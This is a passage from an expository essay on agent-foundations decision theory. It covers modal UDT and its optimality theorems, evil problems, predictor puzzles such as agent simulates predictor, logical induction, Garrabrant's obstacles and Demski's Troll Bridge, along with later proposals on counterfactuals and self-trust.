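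*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a version with money. The player chooses between a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, which is empty if the player's decision theory permits taking it and otherwise contains $2,000. If the theory recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000 when they could have had $2,000. If it recommends the opaque box, they get nothing when they could have had $1,000. Letting followers choose at random doesn't help, because the theory then permits taking the opaque box, so that box is empty.

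Two-boxers often say that one-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem only because the predictor offers them more money. Skalse points out that this defence isn't available here, since players with different theories face identical boxes, and whoever fills the boxes doesn't need to know which theory the player follows. One could reply that the players still face different problems, because a player who knows their own theory has different beliefs about what each choice would bring. But that reply would also rule out some of the usual comparisons in Newcomb's problem.

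A LessWrong commenter had a different objection to drnickbone's examples, arguing that the rival agent wins by thinking longer, since it has to work out what the UDT agent does before choosing. The UDT agent could do just as well if someone told it what the rival decides. On this view, the UDT agent does worse on evil problems because it lacks information, not because of a fault in how it chooses.

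### Optimality with the right axioms

Fallenstein's optimality theorem makes this precise. For every provably extensional problem, there is a true axiom φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get, provided it searches for proofs in PA plus φ. GL can describe this stronger search, because PA plus φ proves ψ exactly when PA proves "φ implies ψ". The proof goes roughly like this:

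1. Since the problem is extensional, each action has one fixed outcome, whoever takes it. Let φ be the complete table of actions and outcomes. It is true, and one can write it as a formula of GL.
2. The table describes agents that take a given action unconditionally. Because the problem is provably extensional, PA plus φ can prove that modal UDT would get the same outcome from that action.
3. The search therefore reaches a proof for the best achievable outcome, unless it stops earlier.
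4. It can't stop earlier at a better outcome. PA plus φ is sound, so the agent would really get that outcome, and no agent can.

This may look like cheating, because φ gives the agent all the answers. Paul Christiano suggested a stronger result that needs less information, and *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves it. On any provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival theory, provided that modal UDT's axioms are true and prove what the rival does and which outcome it gets. Modal UDT can then prove that taking the rival's action would lead to the same outcome, so it either takes that action or stops its search earlier at an outcome at least as good.

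Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff, who also co-wrote the 2014 cooperation paper, found that the axiom doesn't have to be tailored to the problem. It can take the form ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ⊥ is ⊥ with n boxes in front. The axiom ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent, ¬□□⊥ means that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency, and so on. For any formula of GL without variables, some axiom of this form is strong enough to prove or refute it. Modal UDT can therefore work out the table itself, given a large enough n.

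Modal UDT's own evil problem shows how this works. Suppose there are two actions and the agent searches only for proofs in PA. PA proves that the agent will do the same as its double in the problem, so it proves that either action leads to the second-best outcome. The agent finds no proof that an action leads to the best outcome, so it takes action 1, the first on its list. It would take action 2 only if PA proved that it doesn't take action 2, and PA could then prove its own inconsistency. The axiom ¬□□⊥ rules out PA proving its own inconsistency. A version of modal UDT with that axiom can therefore prove that the PA-based agent takes action 1, so it takes action 2 and gets the best outcome.

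The stronger version also has an evil problem, which takes a larger n to solve. Every provably extensional problem has some n large enough to solve it, but no single n is large enough for all of them, and a designer has to choose n without knowing which problems the agent will face. Barasz and colleagues described a similar limit in the prisoner's dilemma. They stated that, in a series of increasingly slow-moving opponents, any agent of the kind they studied that defects against an unconditional defector will not reach cooperation with any opponent beyond some point.

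### Another agent or another action?

The optimality theorem compares modal UDT with other agents that could have been in its place. One can also ask whether the same agent would have done better by taking a different action. *Third-person counterfactuals* calls the first comparison physical and the second logical, and suggests that people really care about the logical one. The physical one is easier to analyze, so Fallenstein, Nate Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran used it in the first version of the theorem, which they proved during Easwaran's two-day visit to MIRI.

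Evil problems look less troubling under the logical comparison. If modal UDT had acted differently on its own evil problem, its double would have too, and the outcome would still have been second-best. Skalse considers a similar defence of a theory that recommends the transparent box. Its followers get $1,000, and if it recommended the opaque box, they would get nothing. But someone with a different theory seems equally right to take the opaque box, so the rational choice would depend on which theory a person already follows.

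One can make the logical comparison precise by saying that action a "leads to" outcome u when PA proves that a implies u and doesn't prove that the agent won't take a. The second condition excludes spurious counterfactuals. If every action leads to some outcome in this sense, modal UDT takes the action whose outcome is best. This result follows almost directly from the order in which modal UDT searches for proofs, so it is only as informative as the definition of "leads to".

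Fallenstein then found a problem in which that definition gives the wrong answer. It is a variant of the 5-and-10 problem with two actions and three outcomes:

- Action 2 always leads to the second-best outcome, so U₂ is A₂.
- Action 1 leads to the best outcome if PA doesn't prove that the agent won't take it, so U₁ is A₁ ∧ ¬□¬A₁, where ∧ means "and".
- Action 1 leads to the worst outcome if PA does prove this, so U₃ is A₁ ∧ □¬A₁.

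If PA is sound, it never proves that an agent won't take an action the agent does take. Anyone who takes action 1 therefore gets the best outcome, and an agent that always takes it without thinking does so. Modal UDT takes action 2, because PA proves A₁ → □¬A₁, "if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that it doesn't":

1. Suppose PA proves A₁ → □¬A₁. Then PA proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome.
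2. Suppose also that the agent takes action 1. PA proves that action 2 leads to the second-best outcome, so the search stops there at the latest. The agent must therefore have found a proof that action 1 leads to the best or the second-best outcome.
3. PA now proves that action 1 leads to two different outcomes, so it proves that the agent doesn't take action 1.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if PA proves A₁ → □¬A₁, the statement is true. PA can carry out this argument itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves the statement.

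Fallenstein explained the result in terms of models. A model of PA is a structure in which all the axioms of PA hold. The ordinary natural numbers are one model, but others also contain "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. In some of these models, such a number encodes a "proof" of something PA doesn't prove. Since PA proves exactly the statements that hold in all its models, modal UDT in effect judges an action by what happens in every model in which it takes that action.

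If the agent doesn't actually take an action, the only models in which it does are strange ones in which PA "proves" that it doesn't. In those models, the search order makes the agent take the action in response to the supposed proof. In Fallenstein's problem, these are exactly the models in which action 1 has the worst outcome. The chicken rule and the top-down search were meant to keep every action open for consideration, but here they keep action 1 open only through models in which it is a bad choice.

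The optimality theorem doesn't cover this problem, because the outcome depends on what PA proves about the agent. Adding the axiom ¬□⊥ makes modal UDT take action 1 here, but one can rebuild the problem around the stronger system, and the agent fails again.

Fallenstein was more worried that nothing signals the mistake. In a problem that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise, an agent that relies on PA alone finds no proof for either action, so it has no reason to expect its default to be good. In the variant of the 5-and-10 problem, however, PA assigns one outcome to each action, and both assignments pass the test for spurious counterfactuals, so modal UDT has chosen optimally by the logical standard.

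## Problems with predictors and the turn to logical induction

The optimality theorem for modal UDT doesn't cover predictors that look for a proof of what the agent will do instead of running it.

### Two universes that no agent can win

Patrick LaVictoire, then a researcher at MIRI, worked with Marcello Herreshoff on a simple pair of such problems. The agent has two actions, a and ¬a, and there is a good and a bad outcome. In the first universe the outcome is good exactly if □(A()=a), that is, if PA proves that the agent takes a. In the second it is good exactly if □(A()=¬a). An agent that always takes a wins in the first universe, and one that always takes ¬a wins in the second. No modal decision theory wins in both:

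1. A modal decision theory refers to the universe only inside □. If PA were inconsistent it would prove everything, so every statement that begins with □ would be true in either universe. The agent would then take the same action in both. PA can prove this conditional.
2. Suppose some theory wins in both universes. Then PA proves that it takes a in the first and ¬a in the second, so PA proves that the two actions differ.
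3. From steps 1 and 2, PA proves that it is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, it is then inconsistent. Since PA is in fact consistent, no such theory exists.

Each evil problem in provability logic is built against one particular decision theory, whereas these two universes are the same for all of them. Giving the agent stronger axioms doesn't help, because the argument covers every modal decision theory. The universes are unfair by the standard of provable extensionality, but UDT was meant for worlds of this kind, which respond to what can be deduced about the agent.

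Another version of modal UDT adds a stronger consistency axiom each time one of its searches fails, so that later searches can use the fact that earlier ones found nothing. LaVictoire conjectured that a predictor with enough axioms of this kind could always predict this agent's action in simple problems. The conjecture is false, and in one such problem the agent does worse than an agent that always takes the same action.

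### Agent simulates predictor

The AI researcher Gary Drescher had found a related difficulty in Newcomb's problem. His predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power rather than a detailed simulation, while the agent has enough power to simulate the predictor completely. The agent can therefore work out what the predictor has done and treats it as settled, so it takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty, whereas an agent with less computing power might have received the million dollars.

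Slepnev formalized the problem in a 2011 post. A later write-up presents a case much like his alongside one in which the agent succeeds. It uses two proof systems, PA and ZFC. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is the stronger of the two and can prove that PA is sound. Action 1 is taking one box and action 2 is taking both. The agent looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds one.

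In the favourable case, the agent searches ZFC proofs up to some large maximum length, and the predictor searches PA for a proof of what the agent does:

1. The agent's search is bounded, so PA can trace it. If the agent takes one box, PA proves that it does.
2. ZFC proves that PA is sound. If PA proves that the agent takes one box, it does.
3. ZFC therefore has a short proof that the agent takes one box exactly if the predictor fills the opaque box. From this it proves that one box yields $1,000,000 and two boxes yield $1,000.
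4. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof of a higher payoff. It takes one box, the predictor finds the proof of this, and the agent gets $1,000,000.

If the proof systems are swapped, the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to the maximum length, and the agent searches all proofs in PA. The predictor's search is now the bounded one, so PA can prove whether the opaque box is full. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both yields $1,001,000, and the agent takes both. If it is empty, PA proves that taking both yields $1,000 and that taking one yields nothing, and the agent again takes both. ZFC has a short proof of this, so the predictor concludes that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the opaque one empty. The agent gets $1,000.

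One reply was that two-boxing may be correct here, because the agent's system, PA, can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent, so the agent has no grounds for trusting the prediction. That is a fair defence of the action, but the reasoning is still puzzling, because PA proves that taking one box yields $0 and doesn't prove that it yields $1,000,000. One might expect PA to prove both if the problem were an ordinary spurious proof, and neither if it were ignorance. Another commenter doubted the setup, because an agent much more powerful than the predictor could simulate the predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts. Such an agent would need some reason to believe that the predictor is usually right.

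### Uncertainty about mathematics

In the second case the agent loses because it has proved too much. Before the agent traces the predictor's computation, the prediction still seems to depend on the agent's choice. A proof-based agent can't use that earlier state, because it has no opinion on a statement until it has a proof. The obvious remedy is to give the agent degrees of belief in statements it hasn't yet proved or refuted.

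Ordinary probability theory doesn't supply these. It requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of this as of 1 + 1 = 2. But a real reasoner who hasn't calculated the digit should give 7 a probability of about 10%. This is called logical uncertainty, and the statistician I. J. Good had recognized the problem by 1950.

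Probabilities also bring back the division by zero for actions that the agent is certain not to take. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argued that adding a little randomness makes the calculation possible but not correct. In their example, an agent is almost certain to take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays struck its hardware. Given that the agent takes the best action, it has probably been damaged and should pay to have itself reset, so the best action looks bad.

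Replacing "PA proves" with "the agent believes" doesn't by itself avoid Löb's theorem either. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) showed that the theorem follows in several standard logics of knowledge and belief once they can express self-referential sentences. In the most common logic of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, so adding Löb's theorem makes the agent "know" every statement.

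### A market in mathematical statements

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) approached logical uncertainty through betting. In their model, a market lists a price for every mathematical statement each day. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. A slow theorem prover publishes more and more proved statements, and traders see the day's prices and decide what to buy and sell.

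Suppose the market keeps pricing "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the theorem prover publishes the statement, each share is worth $1, and the trader gains another 50 cents every day with no further risk. This trader exploits the market, which in general means having limited possible losses and unlimited possible gains. A market is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it using a strategy that can be computed in polynomial time, the usual standard of efficiency.

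"Possible" here means possible given what the theorem prover has published so far. Each day, the definition values a trader's holdings in every assignment of true and false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the published theorems. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid only when someone proved a statement would measure provability instead. The difference matters for statements that PA can neither prove nor refute. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither one separately, and that φ costs 20 cents and ψ 30 cents. Ten shares of each together cost $5 and are worth at least $10 once "φ or ψ" is published. Prices that allow this trade repeatedly are exploitable, so the inductor has to correct them even though neither φ nor ψ is ever settled.

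This criterion implies that the prices converge and that, in the limit, they form a consistent probability distribution. If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, the inductor eventually assigns them high probability, often long before the theorem prover reaches them, because otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying them. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the inductor eventually assigns "the nth digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%.

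For an agent that has to reason about itself, the most useful results concern the inductor's beliefs about its own beliefs. Take the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents". Traders should buy if the price is below 50 cents, because the sentence is then true, and sell otherwise. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require that a trader's orders change continuously with the prices, so between a price at which it buys and a price at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one and uses this continuity to look for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain.

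An agent with a logical inductor can thus assign sensible probabilities to its own actions before it has finished deciding. It learns what its current probabilities are, and in most cases it trusts its future ones, roughly in the sense that it believes whatever it later becomes confident of is probably true. Because of Löb's theorem, PA can't prove the corresponding claim about itself, that whatever it proves is true.

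The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues also did not claim to have solved the problem of counterpossibles, which they illustrated with Fermat's last theorem. In 1993, a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if the theorem were false, for example that certain unusual elliptic curves exist. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, anything follows from its falsehood. A logical inductor probably has reasonable beliefs about such questions while the matter is open, but this isn't guaranteed, and in the limit it assigns probability zero to the theorem being false. The same problem arises for an action that the agent doesn't take.

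### Why the researchers moved on

One researcher who had worked on modal agents concluded that there was probably no deeply useful notion of optimality for modal agents playing against one another. The same researcher found provability logic more restrictive than logical induction, and so had moved most of their thinking about decision theory to logical induction. Another researcher called Garrabrant's framework "a large step forward" because researchers could now write down agents that, in some cases, learn sane beliefs about their own actions and those of others.

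The research also had a broader motive. In a document published by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that assessed MIRI's research, someone on MIRI's side explained that advanced AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. But any generally intelligent system would still have to reason under uncertainty with far too little time to deduce everything, so a theory of such reasoning should make these systems easier to understand.

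None of these accounts gives agent simulates predictor or LaVictoire's universes as the reason for the change, though both fit it well. In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant traces logical induction to June 2013, when he was wondering how to merge an agent's probabilities for two facts that turn out to be logically equivalent. Slepnev and Fallenstein developed modal UDT later. It seems less likely that the predictor problems prompted a search for a replacement than that a separate line of work matured and offered more.

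### An agent that never finds out

Logical induction didn't solve the 5-and-10 problem. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that uses a logical inductor and faces the problem repeatedly. Its utility is A()/10, so taking 5 is worth 0.5 and taking 10 is worth 1. Each time, the agent takes 5 only if its expected utility given that it takes 5 is higher than its expected utility given that it takes 10.

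Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It uses conditional bets, which are cancelled if their condition doesn't hold, to push the expected utility of taking 5 to about 0.5 and that of taking 10 to about 0. The agent takes 5. The trader's bets on taking 5 were accurate, and its bets on taking 10 are cancelled, so it loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. The agent can therefore go on taking 5 forever, without ever testing the false belief about taking 10. Garrabrant regarded this as another form of the spurious counterfactual.

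A reader suggested ensuring that other traders have enough money to keep every action reasonably probable before the decision. Sam Eisenstat answered that this wouldn't make the dominant trader lose money. That trader loses money only if the agent actually takes 10 sometimes.

Under the counterpart of the chicken rule, the agent takes any action whose probability falls below some small number ε. It then learns what taking the 10 is worth and takes it nearly every time. But an agent that makes many decisions will explore some disastrous actions. Exploring also changes how the agent comes to act, which matters if anyone is predicting it.

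In Garrabrant's example, leaving out a scaling factor, the agent's utility is A() + 100 × P(A() = 5), where P is the agent's own logical inductor. An agent that almost always takes 5 gets about 105, while one that almost always takes 10 gets little more than 10. But P can't predict when the agent will explore, so the second term is the same whichever action the agent explores. Taking 10 therefore always appears to give 5 more, so the agent learns to take 10. For the same reason, it learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against a player of similar power that is trying to imitate it.

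Slepnev objected that agents using modal logic or a halting oracle don't need an explicit chicken rule, so the first obstacle seemed to be "about the approximation, not the thing being approximated". Eisenstat agreed about the plain 5-and-10 problem. An inductor that respects simple logical relations and gives probability 1 to whatever has been proved would get it right. But inductors are meant for problems in which the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalize from experience, and Eisenstat thought these would need new ideas. Slepnev's objection also doesn't address the example with the prediction, in which the agent has tried both actions often and still draws the wrong conclusion.

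### Choosing as if one hadn't done the calculation

Garrabrant's second obstacle resembles counterfactual mugging. The agent knows a random bit b and chooses to take either 5 or 10, which it keeps. A much more powerful predictor doesn't know b but can tell what the agent would do in either case. If b = 1, the agent also receives 100 times the predictor's probability that the agent would take 5 if b = 0.

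The best policy is to take 5 when b = 0 and 10 when b = 1. With a perfect predictor, this yields 5 when b = 0 and 110 when b = 1, an average of 57.5. Garrabrant's agent ends up almost always taking 10, for an average of about 10, because when b = 1 it can no longer affect what it would do if b were 0, and when b = 0 it gains nothing from the prediction. Garrabrant compared this with poker, and with people who refuse to answer harmless questions so that a refusal won't reveal when they have a secret.

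An agent that hasn't yet learned b would want to commit to taking 5 when b = 0, so it would prefer a different decision theory. UDT solves the problem for ordinary information by choosing a policy according to the agent's prior, the probabilities it had before observing anything. A logical inductor has no such prior. Its probabilities change as traders win and lose money, and nobody knew how to combine them with UDT's choice of policies.

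The agent simulates predictor problem seems to require the same missing ability. The agent would do better to choose its policy from the state it was in before it calculated the prediction. But it must do some calculation to choose a policy at all, so it needs a way to tell which results to ignore.

### Troll Bridge

The counterexample that Eisenstat used against the proof-length conjecture later became better known as a story, which Abram Demski told in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying on its side is worth 0. A troll blows up the bridge, for a utility of −10, if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent takes the action with the best provable utility and stays put in case of a tie. Within PA, one can argue as follows:

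1. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent would do so only if PA also proved a better result for crossing. PA then proves two different results for something the agent does, so PA is inconsistent.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to −10.
4. So if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, it does. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10.

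The agent doesn't cross the bridge, which is defensible because it can't prove that PA is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. Demski objected to the agent's reason for not crossing, since it is certain that the bridge would explode when it should be unsure.

With probabilities, the agent makes the wrong decision. Consider an agent that crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected utility. The first clause is a chicken rule, and the troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of it. Suppose the agent has proved that crossing leads to the bad result. Crossing then has the lower expected utility, so the agent could cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns this into a proof that crossing is bad. The argument doesn't depend on the size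 of the risk. If the explosion lowered utility by only 0.000001 and a safe crossing still brought 10, the agent would refuse to cross.

Experience doesn't seem to help. Suppose the agent explores at random and the troll also punishes crossings that come from exploration. According to Demski, an agent with a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, then discover the Löbian proof and stop. He left out the proof for this case, and at least one reader of a later discussion doubted that the argument carries over, since the outcome depends heavily on how quickly the inductor accepts what has been proved.

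Another commenter thought the agent's reasoning was quite sane. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Demski replied that a chess player considering an unusual move shouldn't conclude that the rest of the game would go badly because only a mad player would make that move. The player has to work out the move's consequences first, because they determine whether it is mad.

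The chicken rule, or a top-down search that serves the same purpose, keeps agents from rejecting good actions because of spurious proofs. But with the rule, agents find another kind of spurious proof in Troll Bridge. Demski noted that the kind the rule prevents is much more common, so simply dropping the rule would make things worse.

### Attempts since then

Eisenstat at first took Troll Bridge to show that an agent's counterfactual beliefs needn't follow from its other beliefs. An agent could then prove that crossing leads to −10 and still expect a good result if it crossed. Demski objected that if such an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its ordinary conditional ones, it can be offered a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. Eisenstat came to accept this.

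In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski proposed a compromise in which the agent computes conditional and counterfactual expectations separately. The two agree in every real situation but may differ in a merely supposed one. Suppose again that PA proves that crossing is bad. The conditional expectation of crossing falls, but the counterfactual one can stay high, so the agent crosses for an ordinary reason and the troll leaves the bridge alone. The Löbian argument fails at that step, so PA never proves that crossing is bad and the two expectations never actually differ. Demski lacked a set of rules that would make them agree through learning without forcing the counterfactual expectation to conform to every proof. He wrote that he hadn't yet constructed a solution, and that none of his proposals dealt with problems like counterfactual mugging.

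Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, returned to UDT with probabilities in place of proofs. They asked when an agent would have no wish to change its own decision procedure, a test that Garrabrant's agent fails in his second problem. The version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that utility depends only on how a policy makes the agent behave. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is one without it that produces the same behavior and is therefore just as good. Demski and colleagues found this result unsatisfying, because a realistic agent can't settle every future decision in one calculation.

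Wei Dai's original version chooses one action at a time, and the result needs a further assumption to cover it. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too, and it would gain by rewriting itself to choose whole policies. Demski and colleagues had to assume that the agent faces no such coordination problems, and they admitted that the result relies too heavily on this assumption.

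They present these results as mathematical sketches. They are optimistic partly because Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Troll Bridge is a reason for some caution, since Löb's theorem still misleads a probabilistic agent that accepts whatever it can prove. The theorems also assume an agent that already has a prior and an expected utility for every action it might take. Garrabrant's two obstacles concern how an agent still working out the mathematics could obtain that prior and those expected utilities.
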